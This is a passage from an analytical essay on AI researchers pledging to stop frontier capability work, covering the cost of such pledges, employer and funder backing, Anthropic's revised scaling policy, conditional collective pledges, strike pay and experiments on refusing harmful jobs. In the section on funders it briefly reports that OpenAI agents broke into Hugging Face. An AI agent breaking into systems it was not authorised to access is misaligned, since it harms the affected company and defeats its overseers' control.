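The illustrative researcher with $1 million in savings would break her pledge only for an offer that multiplied her savings by six, so her price is $5 million. Suppose a funder promises her an extra $200,000 a year for four years if she keeps the pledge. She would then have $1.8 million by keeping it, and an offer would have to leave her with six times that, or $10.8 million. Her price rises to $9.8 million. In general, if B is the backing, S her savings and V the strength of her objection,

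R = (S + B)e^V − S.

In a market where she gets two offers a year, none below $3 million, her chance of keeping the pledge for three years rises from 6 to 36 per cent. If the funder gave her the $800,000 unconditionally, her price would still be $9 million. Most of the effect comes from her having more money rather than from the threat of losing it.

The result depends on the assumption that she judges an offer by the proportion it adds to her wealth. If she instead wants $5 million more than she would otherwise have, the backing raises her price to only $5.8 million and her chance to 11 per cent.

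### What an employer can offer

An employer can help a pledger most by letting her stay. With a written right to decline capability projects, a researcher could move to other work and keep her salary, her unvested shares and, if she is foreign, her visa. British doctors have a similar right under the Abortion Act of 1967. Those with a conscientious objection can generally decline to take part in abortions and carry on with the rest of the job. But a frontier laboratory has less other work to offer than a hospital, because capability work is its main business. Someone would also have to decide which projects count as capability work, and a manager who resented a refusal could still give the researcher poor reviews or smaller grants of new shares.

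Paid leave on grounds of conscience would let a researcher stop work immediately and then decide what to do next. Someone who became uneasy in her eighth month could wait for her vesting cliff at home instead of training models until it passed. Employers already pay people not to work when it serves their interests. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind required some departing British staff to stay away from competitors for up to a year, on pay. Such terms can keep a researcher out of capability work for a year, whatever she thinks about AI.

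A company could also let shares keep vesting after a resignation over safety. The contract of Anthropic's chief financial officer already gives him some extra vesting if he leaves for "good reason", and a board could add a serious safety dispute to those reasons and extend the term to researchers. People leaving for a rival might then claim to be worried about safety, so the company would probably pay only those who stayed out of capability work until their shares had vested. Anyone who broke that pledge would lose their unvested shares, a penalty that existing pledges lack. But courts in California, where several leading laboratories have their headquarters, generally refuse to enforce terms that penalise people for joining a competitor. The leaver would also keep a financial interest in the company's success, which embarrassed Jacob Coxon at Stanford.

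Exit terms without gagging clauses let departing employees explain why they left. They also protect vested shares from the kind of threat OpenAI made to Daniel Kokotajlo, but they don't replace any lost pay.

The table shows how much the researcher in the worked example would lose over the next two years, in millions of dollars, if she stopped capability work after 24 months at a laboratory.

| What the employer offers | Share price unchanged | Share price doubled at the start |
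|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| A year of paid leave, with vesting, before she resigns | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Shares that keep vesting after she resigns | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A right to decline capability work and stay | 0 | 0 |

### What laboratories offer now

OpenAI and Anthropic protect staff who speak up about safety, but their published policies do much less for those who want to stop working on more powerful models. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith or who refuse "to participate in misconduct". Misconduct means breaking the law, regulations or OpenAI's own policies, or endangering health and safety at work. The policy would therefore protect a researcher who refused to join in a deliberate breach of the company's safety rules, but not one who refused to do the ordinary work of training a better model, which breaks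 no rule.

OpenAI handles worries about AI safety separately. Its compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may conclude that they are. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who want to report problems, judged the policy the most comprehensive among frontier companies. Whistleblower law has a similar gap. Staff who called for a "right to warn" in 2024 complained that ordinary protections focus on illegal conduct (Bullock and Arnold 2025).

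Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, commits the company to letting staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and protecting them from retaliation. It also rules out non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. According to Quartz, OpenAI said in 2024 that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. Both companies thus offer the cheapest item on the list, but neither's policy on raising concerns includes a right to decline capability work, take leave on grounds of conscience or continue vesting after resigning over safety, although individual contracts may be more generous.

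Staff at Google DeepMind in London have asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. The union said that 98 per cent of its members who voted at DeepMind backed the campaign. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily. According to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*, the unions had asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and such bargaining does not cover business strategy. A right to refuse projects might count as either a working condition or a matter of strategy, so Google could argue that it falls outside the scope of bargaining.

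On 12 November 2026 the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles recognition disputes, to let them hold a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The vote had not been held by 1 December. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) describes the organisers as mainly concerned with weapons and surveillance. Depending on its wording, a right won on those grounds might not cover someone who objects to making Gemini, Google's main AI model, more capable.

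### What a funder can offer

A funder can top up the salary of someone who works at a nonprofit or university, or pay her living costs between jobs. Six months at the nonprofit salary in the worked example would cost $100,000. That is far less than the $4.6 million she gives up, but she may not have that much cash if she can't yet sell her shares. A grant alone would not solve the visa problem for a foreign researcher in the United States, so a funder would do better to pay an institute to hire her.

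Replacing forfeited equity costs far more. Technology companies often grant new recruits extra shares to make up for those they lose by leaving a rival, so researchers who move between laboratories lose much less money than those who leave them all. A charity would struggle to do the same. Unvested awards at Anthropic were worth about $25 million per employee at the listing price. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to an Associated Press article published by KSL. That sum would replace the unvested shares of about 320 average Anthropic employees. A funder that capped its payments could still have covered the vested shares that Kokotajlo risked.

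Computing power is easier to share. At the earlier illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour, 1,000 chips cost about $22 million a year, and many researchers could take turns using them. A funder would also get research for its money. But it could not buy access to unreleased models or the records of their training, because only the laboratories can grant it.

No known scheme replaces the pay or equity of people who leave frontier laboratories over safety. Some general career grants might help them. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, offered money to people moving into work on catastrophic risks.

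The nearest thing to a leaver scheme is legal aid for whistleblowers. AIWI lists organisations that offer free legal advice and grants towards whistleblowers' costs, each choosing its own cases and amounts. One of them, LASST, pays legal expenses for current and former AI staff and their supporters if the legal issue is in the United States, according to AIWI's *LASST*. LASST's fund may not be operating. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last changed in April 2026, lists it as inactive. Such a fund would help someone whom a laboratory sued or dismissed, but not a researcher who resigned quietly and needed money for rent.

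### A promise that Anthropic withdrew

A pledger who relies on an employer's backing needs to know that the employer won't withdraw it. Anthropic has already withdrawn one important promise. In 2023 it promised, in the words of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks at acceptable levels. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, took this to mean that Anthropic would stop building its models if it could not ensure they were safe.

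Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the promise. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Firstpost. This applies the replaceability argument to a company. In the current version, Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

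Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the delay lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risks, and the delay lasts until Anthropic's own precautions are as good as theirs. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but others cannot rely on it to do so.

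The change has a reasonable defence. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank GovAI, concludes that admitting constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company would not honour in practice. If so, the old promise was always weaker than it seemed, which is not reassuring to anyone who joined Anthropic because of it.

The promise concerned the training of models, and Anthropic did not break its word to any individual pledger. But competition would put similar pressure on a right to decline capability work. A laboratory needs its best researchers most when it has fallen behind, so it has the strongest reason to narrow the right just when a worried researcher most wants to use it. Anthropic's commitment on gagging clauses is part of the same policy, which its board can amend after consulting the trust that helps to oversee the company. Anthropic has issued nine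 versions of the policy in less than three years. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

A pledger would be safer with terms in her own contract, which a company can't normally rewrite without her agreement. She would be safer still if an independent trustee held her unvested shares. But most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, so the contract would have to cover dismissal as well as resignation.

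### Funders who depend on laboratory shares

A growing share of charities' money comes from AI laboratories, though the two don't compete. Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, according to KSL. Some employees have also pledged shares. Coefficient Giving's founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic and moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The OpenAI Foundation received 26 per cent of OpenAI, then worth $130 billion, in the company's restructuring that year, according to The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников*, a Russian report that cites Reuters.

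Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). He made the projection before Anthropic's listing, and it depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Most of the money may go to causes such as global health. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support some safety research more directly. They helped to pay for the *AI Safety Fund*, which the Frontier Model Forum, their joint industry body, now runs.

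A funder that holds shares in AI laboratories could lose money if the restraint it paid for succeeded. Suppose a charity has $10 billion, including $8 billion in laboratory shares, and gives $4.6 million to each of 200 researchers who leave AI laboratories, a total of $920 million. If their departure and the publicity around it helped cause a slowdown that cut share prices by 30 per cent, the charity would lose another $2.4 billion.

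A fall in laboratory share prices matters less to pledgers than it may seem, because the laboratories' offers would fall too and a pledger would need less money to turn them down. A charity that had promised to replace forfeited shares at their current value would also owe less. Once any lock-up had ended, it could sell enough shares to cover its promises in cash.

Choosing whom to support is harder. Donors who made their fortunes at a laboratory, and whose friends still work there, may find it more natural to fund safety research than to pay the company's best engineers to leave. Whether they have turned down such proposals is unknown. Coefficient Giving does support independent scrutiny of laboratories. Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had asked for that investigation, so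 this is little evidence of whether a funder would pay for work that a laboratory opposed. Governments depend less on any one company's shares, but they may want their own country's laboratories to stay ahead.

### Objections to paying people to stop

Many people would object to paying researchers for leaving work they should not have done. In the worked example, a researcher who never joins the laboratory gives up $9.2 million. One who joins, does capability work for two years and then resigns with her shares still vesting gives up only $0.6 million. She is $8.6 million better off than the researcher who never joined, and the laboratory has had two years of her work.

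The scheme could also encourage people to join laboratories. A graduate who was unsure about a laboratory job would have less to fear from taking it if she knew somebody would cover her losses when she left. Governments face this problem when they buy back fishing licences to protect fish stocks. The economists Colin Clark, Gordon Munro and Rashid Sumaila showed in a 2005 model that fishers who expect a buyback have a reason to invest in more boats beforehand.

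A backer could reply that it is paying to change what people do next, and that the next year of work matters most when the researcher is already inside a laboratory. It could limit payments to people hired before the announcement. That would remove the incentive to join, though new recruits might still expect a second scheme, and it would not remove the unfairness. The backer could also pay people who never joined, but it would have to work out which of them the laboratories would have hired.

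Payment may also make a pledger less convincing. Coxon could point out that he had left Anthropic without any of its shares. If a charity had compensated him for them, his resignation would have shown only that he had been offered a good deal, and critics could have called him a paid campaigner. This is a serious drawback for people who resign mainly to warn the public. It matters much less for those who only want to stop doing the work, because a pretraining researcher who has stopped is no longer training models, even if the public doubts her motives.

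Unpaid sacrifice is a biased sign of how worried people are, because it is easier for those with savings, as Coxon had. If a colleague stays because she has student debts and a sick parent, the public may wrongly infer that she is less worried. Modest financial support would let more people act on their beliefs while still leaving a visible sacrifice. If a funder gave the departing researcher in the table $1 million, she would still lose $3.6 million.

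A funder could answer much of both objections by paying every pledger the same salary, whether or not she had ever worked at a laboratory, and not compensating anyone for forfeited shares. Joining a laboratory first would then bring no extra payment from the funder, and researchers who left one would still visibly give up a large sum. But this would close little of the pay gap. In the worked example, even matching the laboratory's full salary would cover only $1.2 million of the $9.2 million difference, because the rest is shares.

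## The view that researchers should pledge only together

Backing reduces what a lone pledger loses but doesn't make her refusal more effective, because the laboratory still hires the next candidate. Some people therefore want researchers to pledge only in groups, with no one bound until enough others have signed. A laboratory that can easily replace one engineer would struggle to replace three hundred, and nobody would give up her pay for a pledge with too few signers to have an effect.

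Replacement gets harder as more people leave, because laboratories have to hire less productive candidates. In the earlier illustration, the field lost only 30 units of capability work a year when its best researcher left. If the next two researchers, who produce 95 and 90 units, also left, and their replacements could produce only 50 and 30, the field would lose 135 units, or 45 for each of the three. A group can also bargain. Astral Codex Ten argues that if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out, their company would want to negotiate whether or not the law required it.

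The laboratories have a similar problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares them to two players who each do better by carrying on, whatever the other does, but who would both be better off if both stopped. Companies also fear that agreeing among themselves to pause could get them into trouble under competition law, according to The Irish Times. *Pacing the Frontier* left this problem to governments, whereas a collective pledge would let employees try to solve it themselves.

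### The May 2026 proposal

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes such a pledge in two steps. Organisers would first survey staff at the frontier laboratories, asking whether they would publicly sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what stops them. In the draft, each signer promises to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier laboratory sign the same statement. The author leaves both numbers open.

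If enough people liked some version, the organisers would build a secure website to collect pledges. Signers would give their real names and prove where they work, and the organisers would publish the names only if the condition was met. Until then, the site would show how many people had signed at each laboratory, under labels such as "Org. A" instead of company names. The count would let signers see a walkout coming and prepare for it. The author thinks it would also impress governments more than another open letter, because it would show how many people were willing to make a personal sacrifice.

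Signers could revoke their pledge if their circumstances changed, and should do so if they left the laboratory where they signed. Being able to revoke makes signing less frightening, but it also lets people withdraw as the count approaches N, just before they would have to act. Organisers could stop withdrawals for a few weeks once the count was close to N.

The author expects several barriers. Some researchers don't think their work is dangerous, or believe that the benefits of advanced AI outweigh the risks. Others could not live without pay for K months, or would risk their jobs, reputations or, if they are foreign, visas. Chinese researchers might also attract government scrutiny. Some people may not sign because they doubt that a walkout would change anything. The condition is a good answer to that doubt, but it doesn't help people who can't go without pay.

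The author has not fully solved how to check that signers work where they say they do without alerting their employers. The survey would probably also need approval from a research ethics board, so it would need a university or similar partner. The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who would.

The author thinks even a failure would be useful, because it would show that researchers are reluctant to act and that governments should not leave the industry to regulate itself. But a legislator who saw a count of 27 might just as easily conclude that insiders are not very worried.

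### Which laboratories have to join

The author's first list of frontier laboratories names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Because N applies to each of them, the pledge can take effect only if even the laboratory with the fewest willing staff has N of them. thezvi compared an early count of signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* with the number of employees on LinkedIn and found that about 4 per cent had signed across the companies, but only 199 of 10,219 (1.9 per cent) at Google. Signing it required no further action. If one in ten of the Google signers would also walk out, the pledge could take effect there only if N were no higher than about 20. Losing so few people would hardly disturb a company of that size unless they included its leading researchers. They might, since thezvi also found that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known people had signed.

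A commenter on the proposal raised the opposite problem, that laboratories outside the pledge would carry on. In May 2026 OpenAI's best model scored 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and Meta's scored 155. The commenter estimated that the leading score was rising by 13.6 points a year, so a five-point gap equalled four to five months. They put the laboratories they trusted least two to five months behind and concluded that a year's pause would need xAI's staff to join. The author replied that Meta and xAI were already on the list, but agreed that second-tier models were not far behind.

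If the best laboratory outside the pledge is four months behind and keeps working at the same speed, it will reach the old frontier after four months and then pass it. A walkout would therefore delay the frontier by about four months, whether it lasts six months or twelve. Any months after the fourth would cost the signers money and give the outside laboratory a lead, although governments might use the time to act.

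The list leaves out ByteDance, for example, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic for researchers. Adding more Chinese companies would fix that but make the condition harder to meet, since nobody knows whether any of their staff would sign. The author asks whether Western researchers would take part without them.

The same commenter suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author thinks a walkout would still slow the laboratories, but agrees that researchers may soon lose the power to do this. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code. If models come to do most of the research as well, a walkout will matter much less.

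### A threshold game

A simple game with illustrative figures shows what the condition achieves. Each researcher who leaves loses $1 million (c). If at least 100 researchers (N) leave, there is a pause worth $3 million (b) to every researcher, including those who kept working. If fewer leave, there is no pause. The table shows what one researcher gains or loses, in millions of dollars.

| Others who leave (or sign) | She keeps working | She leaves unconditionally | She signs a conditional pledge |
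|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 99 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Exactly 99 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 or more | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A researcher who leaves unconditionally gains only if exactly 99 others also leave, since otherwise her departure doesn't affect whether the total reaches 100. If p is the chance of that, she gains on average only when pb is greater than c. Suppose there are 1,000 researchers, and each has about a 10 per cent chance of leaving. The chance that exactly 99 of the others leave is a little over 4 per cent, so her departure brings her an average benefit of about $125,000 and costs her $1 million. If everyone reasons this way, nobody leaves, although 100 people who left together would each be $2 million better off.

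The conditional pledge removes the loss in the first row. If too few people sign, she keeps her job and is no worse off than she would be without the pledge. Crowdfunding sites often use the same rule, charging backers only if a project reaches its target.

In practice, signing carries some risk even if the pledge never takes effect. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a researcher's name leaks and she loses $1 million as a result, signing costs her $50,000 on average. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed in 1998 that an organiser should pay people who sign such agreements if too few others join. A payment of more than $50,000 would make up for the risk of a leak.

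The last row contains a harder problem, because a researcher who is sure that 100 others will sign does better by not signing. She gets the pause and keeps her pay. Organisers can discourage this by setting N close to the number of people who might seriously sign, so that nobody can rely on the others to reach it. If they set N too high, the pledge never takes effect.

### Breaking the pledge once it takes effect

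The condition decides only when the walkout begins. On the first morning, each signer can still go to work, or to a rival. Suppose that a rival offers her a bonus g to start immediately, and that her staying out raises the chance that the pause holds by x. If she counts only these gains and losses, she keeps her word when

xb > c + g.

If exactly 100 people have signed and she is certain that the other 99 will keep the pledge, x is 1 and she will refuse any bonus below $2 million. But if each of the others has a 99 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that they all do is only 37 per cent, and a bonus of about $110,000 is enough to make her leave.

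Organisers could allow for some defections by waiting for 130 signatures when the pause needs only 100 people. If each signer is 80 per cent likely to keep her word, the pause has an 84 per cent chance of holding. But each signer would know that her own decision has only about a 6 per cent chance of determining whether the pause holds. That makes keeping her pledge worth about $170,000 to her, and she would go back to work even without a bonus. The extra signatures help only if most people keep promises for other reasons, such as loyalty to the group or a belief that the work is wrong.

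A successful walkout also raises the bonus, because researchers become scarcer and laboratories bid more for them. The first signers to give in can probably get the best terms. Once the organisers publish the names, any laboratory outside the pledge has a list of skilled people who have stopped work. Some signers may also leave before the walkout begins. A signer who sees the count approaching N could accept a job at a laboratory outside the pledge, revoke her pledge as the rules ask, and do the same work there without breaking a promise.

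### OpenAI's staff in November 2023

OpenAI's staff made a collective threat that succeeded within days. The board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Within the week Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

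The threat was credible because other jobs were waiting. The signers wrote that Microsoft "has assured us there are positions for all OpenAI employees", according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, offered to match the full pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, Fortune (2023) reports. He extended the offer to staff on American visas. Leaving therefore seemed unlikely to cost employees much, and those who expected to sell shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion had a lot to gain from Altman's return.

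Some of the staff may have been bluffing. Wccftech relays a Business Insider report in which current and former employees said they had not really wanted to join Microsoft, where they would have lost equity and the share sale, and that some had felt pressure to sign. Investors were also pressing the board to bring Altman back, so the letter was not the only reason he returned. Nobody had to carry out the threat, so it is not known how many of the 747 would have left.

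Job offers from Microsoft strengthened the threat OpenAI's staff made in 2023 to leave, but similar offers would tempt researchers to break a pledge to stop capability work. At Microsoft, the staff would have done much the same capability work under Altman, and the field would have lost only the time it took them to move. Researchers who pledged to stop such work could threaten their employer as convincingly only if enough jobs outside capability work were waiting for them.

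Researchers who pledged together would also be asking for more than OpenAI's staff did. OpenAI's directors could satisfy the staff by resigning, and the company's business continued. A laboratory that agreed to stop improving its models would give up much of what its investors had paid for.

### The scientists who stopped work on mirror life

The idea behind the May 2026 proposal came partly from the halt to research on mirror life. Thirty-eight scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 that bacteria built from mirror-image molecules might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. Some of them were giving up their own plans, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who had been working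 towards a mirror cell until she studied the risks.

These scientists gave up a project but kept their posts, and they could go on studying ordinary synthetic cells and single mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so nobody had to abandon a nearly finished product. They also faced little financial pressure to continue, since the work depended mainly on research grants and no company was offering scientists millions of dollars to build mirror bacteria.

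In the threshold game, c was small for these scientists and g was close to zero. Few groups could do the work, so a small number of people could stop most of it, and they did so without a formal condition. The halt is good evidence that researchers can agree to stop work over a danger nobody has yet seen. But it is only two years old and has never been tested by high pay.

### Strike pay

Unions have long helped members who cannot afford to stop work by collecting dues in ordinary times and using them to pay strikers. In 2023 the United Auto Workers paid members $500 a week while they were on strike against the big Detroit carmakers.

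A similar fund for AI researchers would need to cover higher living costs but would not have to match their pay. If 100 people at each of the seven laboratories went on strike for six months and each received $10,000 a month, the fund would need $42 million. If 1,000 employees each paid in $1,000 a month, they would raise $12 million in a year, enough for 200 strikers. A few of the people who became multimillionaires through Anthropic's listing could supply the rest. Organisers could return the money if the pledge never took effect. The strikers would also not have to rely on a charity that holds laboratory shares.

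Monthly strike pay stops when someone goes back to work, so it gives her a reason to stay out. If she would receive s in total, she keeps her word when

xb + s > c + g.

In the example with 130 signers, s would have to be about $830,000 even if no rival offered a bonus. Six months of strike pay at $10,000 a month comes to $60,000. That is far too little to hold someone who thinks only about money to the pledge, but it might be enough for a signer who wants to keep her promise and has rent to pay.

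### The legal risks of organising

Employees of several laboratories began organising in September 2026. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff wants to help them hold companies to their safety commitments. According to The Irish Times, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the coalition and encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

Astral Codex Ten points out that American law gives some protection to two or more employees who act together over working conditions, even without an official union. The essay suggests choosing demands that affect both safety and the workplace, such as the staffing of safety teams, or protection for researchers whose jobs AI may automate. It would probably not help to argue that working conditions would suffer if AI destroyed the world, because the law disregards harms that would damage everything else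 just as much.

Even lawful strikers can lose their jobs in practice, because American employers may permanently replace them in many strikes if they can find replacements. The law generally does not protect supervisors, who may include senior researchers who manage teams. It also does not usually protect people who come to work but refuse part of their duties. The May 2026 proposal would let signers do this by working only on safety projects, so this option may be among the riskiest even though it looks the least drastic.

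A company can also dismiss people for other stated reasons. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, accusing them of leaking information about experiments with a model design that is harder to monitor. The essay says the accusations now seem to be false.

Agreements between staff at rival laboratories raise competition law questions. The essay argues that unions face less scrutiny than companies, so employees of OpenAI and Anthropic could agree to refuse work even if their managers could not legally agree to cancel it. It concedes that such a deal might be borderline legal, especially if it looked like a secret arrangement between the two chief executives or had nothing to do with working conditions. This is a blogger's reading of the law, and a signer would need a lawyer's advice.

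Google DeepMind staff in Britain have considered something close to a collective restraint pledge. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* describes "research strikes", in which they would abstain from work likely to significantly improve Gemini and other core products. They object mainly to military uses, so they might resume work on Gemini if the company met their demands.

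The unions want a recognition vote covering about 1,200 people in London. Recognition would not settle whether they could safely strike. British law protects strikers only if their union has won a separate strike ballot and the dispute is mainly about employment matters, so a strike to slow Gemini's development might not qualify. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs for years and worries about losing staff. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over the company's military contracts, told her that a strike would be too damaging for the company, but Liguori added that she was not saying one was close.

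## Evidence on how far pay and excuses change behaviour

A laboratory can raise its offer to a researcher who has pledged not to advance capabilities, and she may find an excuse for accepting it. Nobody has followed a group of pledgers while laboratories bid for them, so most of the evidence on how often this works comes from scientists choosing between jobs, workers in industries the public dislikes, students playing games for small sums, and lottery winners. Job moves at AI companies are more relevant but harder to interpret.

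### Taking less pay for the freedom to publish

Scientists may accept lower pay for work they value, but comparing salaries across scientists can hide this, because the best scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern avoided this problem by comparing the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist had received. Employers that let staff take more part in science, for example by publishing, offered less money. The pattern held when Stern left out academic jobs, but it depended on comparing each scientist's own offers.

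The roughly 20 per cent discount that Sanders and Schneier mention comes from research of this kind, and it is far smaller than the gap between laboratory and nonprofit pay. But some scientists care much more than the average, and the discount does not show how much more pay they would have given up.

The research on AI academics moving to industry has a different weakness. Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) found, as described earlier, that young and highly cited researchers were 100 times more likely to move than ten-year veterans with average citations. We can't tell from that ratio how many moved. If, for illustration, one veteran in a thousand left each year, one in ten of the young, highly cited researchers would leave, and 73 per cent of that group would still be at universities after three years.

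The study also cannot isolate the effect of money, since someone who joins a company usually gets more computing power and new colleagues as well. It tracks people through their papers, which show where they work but not which offers they declined.

### Extra pay for work that people think is wrong

If people dislike doing harm, employers should have to pay more for harmful work. The economist Robert Frank, in *What price the moral high ground?* (1996), looked for this extra pay among college graduates. He found that even crude measures of a job's moral satisfaction explained wage differences better than the usual measures of education and experience. The more satisfying jobs paid less, and men who chose them took the same pay cut as women, though women chose them more often.

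Frank also asked students at Cornell University whether they would rather write advertisements for the American Cancer Society or for Camel cigarettes at the same salary. Nearly nine in ten preferred the charity, and on average they wanted about $24,000 a year more to switch, a large sum for a new graduate in the 1990s. But the choice was hypothetical, and no student had to turn down a real job. Frank's wage data cover real salaries, but satisfying jobs may differ from others in ways he could not measure, such as shorter hours.

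Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, combined wage data with experiments. They asked people in Switzerland to rate the morality of industries, then compared the ratings with the wages that tens of thousands of employees reported between 2010 and 2016. Hourly wages were 7.4 to 14.8 per cent higher in industries rated one standard deviation more immoral, depending on the list of industries and on who rated them. The comparison controlled for age, experience, management duties and several other factors, but weapons and tobacco companies may still pay more for reasons unrelated to morality.

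These premiums are weak evidence of how much money it would take to hire a determined pledger. An employer only has to pay enough to attract the last worker it needs, who may have little objection to the work. If enough people would sell tobacco for an extra 10 per cent, that premium will fill every job, even if half the population would refuse at any wage.

An experiment with 240 students in Zurich came closer to measuring refusals. Schneider and colleagues first had the students play a game in which they could earn more by lying, at the risk of reducing a donation for malaria treatment. This separated the 66 students who lied for gain from the rest. The students then spent 15 rounds in an artificial labour market, naming the wage they wanted for writing advice to a stranger.

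In some markets the writer gave honest advice, while in others the writer had to recommend the one harmful option as the best, which was likely to cost the stranger money and reduce a donation to UNICEF. After each round, everyone in the market saw photographs of the workers and a record of who had been hired and what they had earned.

Nearly everybody applied to write honest advice. The scrupulous students applied to write dishonest advice in 61.6 per cent of rounds, compared with 90.6 per cent for those who had lied. Among the scrupulous students, 21.5 per cent never applied to write dishonest advice, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. They could have asked for up to 50 francs a round, when the wage for honest advice was about 3 francs. Dishonest advice paid 2.58 francs more on average, and the gap widened over the rounds.

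If the scrupulous students were spread evenly across the markets, about one student in six refused the dishonest job in every round. This supports the view that some people will keep refusing even when they see others get paid. But the students only had to refuse for a single session, and refusing typically cost them only a few francs a round, so the result can't show how many people would keep refusing several million dollars for three years.

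### When someone else will do the job

In that first experiment, a student who refused could prevent some harm, because the job might go unfilled. In the second, with 354 participants, refusing could not prevent harm, because companies always filled four harmful jobs in each round, using simulated workers if the students asked for too much pay. Students who took the jobs had to send Americans a false statement playing down the number of children killed by guns, and move money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which campaigns against gun control.

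Anyone hired could pay 0.2 francs to move less money, an option the simulated workers never took. A student who cared only about results should therefore have applied for the job and reduced the damage. Many scrupulous students still did not apply, and those who did asked for an average of 1.98 francs, compared with 1.13 francs for the others.

| | First experiment: refusing can prevent harm | Second experiment: the job is always filled |
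|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which scrupulous students applied for the harmful job | 61.6% | 79.4% |
| Rounds in which the other students applied | 90.6% | 96.8% |
| Extra pay for the harmful job over a neutral one | 2.58 francs | 0.53 francs |

Of these studies, the second experiment tests the replaceability argument most directly, and it counts against the idea that people refuse only in order to change the outcome. One participant asked to leave the session on moral grounds, giving up substantial earnings despite knowing that leaving would not affect the donations. A research assistant took the empty place, much as another chemist would take the weapons job if George refused it in Bernard Williams's example.

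Replaceability may still weaken people's reluctance. The scrupulous students stayed out in 38 per cent of rounds in the first experiment and 21 per cent in the second. This drop would roughly fit the earlier illustration, which assumed that half of a researcher's objection came from what her refusal prevented. But the experiments also differed in the task, the pay and the alternative jobs, so the drop might have little to do with replaceability.

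Some of the results support critics of pledges. The students who had lied were more likely to be hired for harmful jobs, by 21.5 percentage points in the second experiment. Across the harmful jobs and a comparable set of beneficial ones, the scrupulous students paid for the better outcome in 40 per cent of cases and the others in 16 per cent. This supports the claim that when scrupulous people refuse harmful work, it tends to go to people who care less about limiting the harm, though an AI laboratory may give one engineer much less room to limit harm than these students had.

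### Mice, markets and repeated offers

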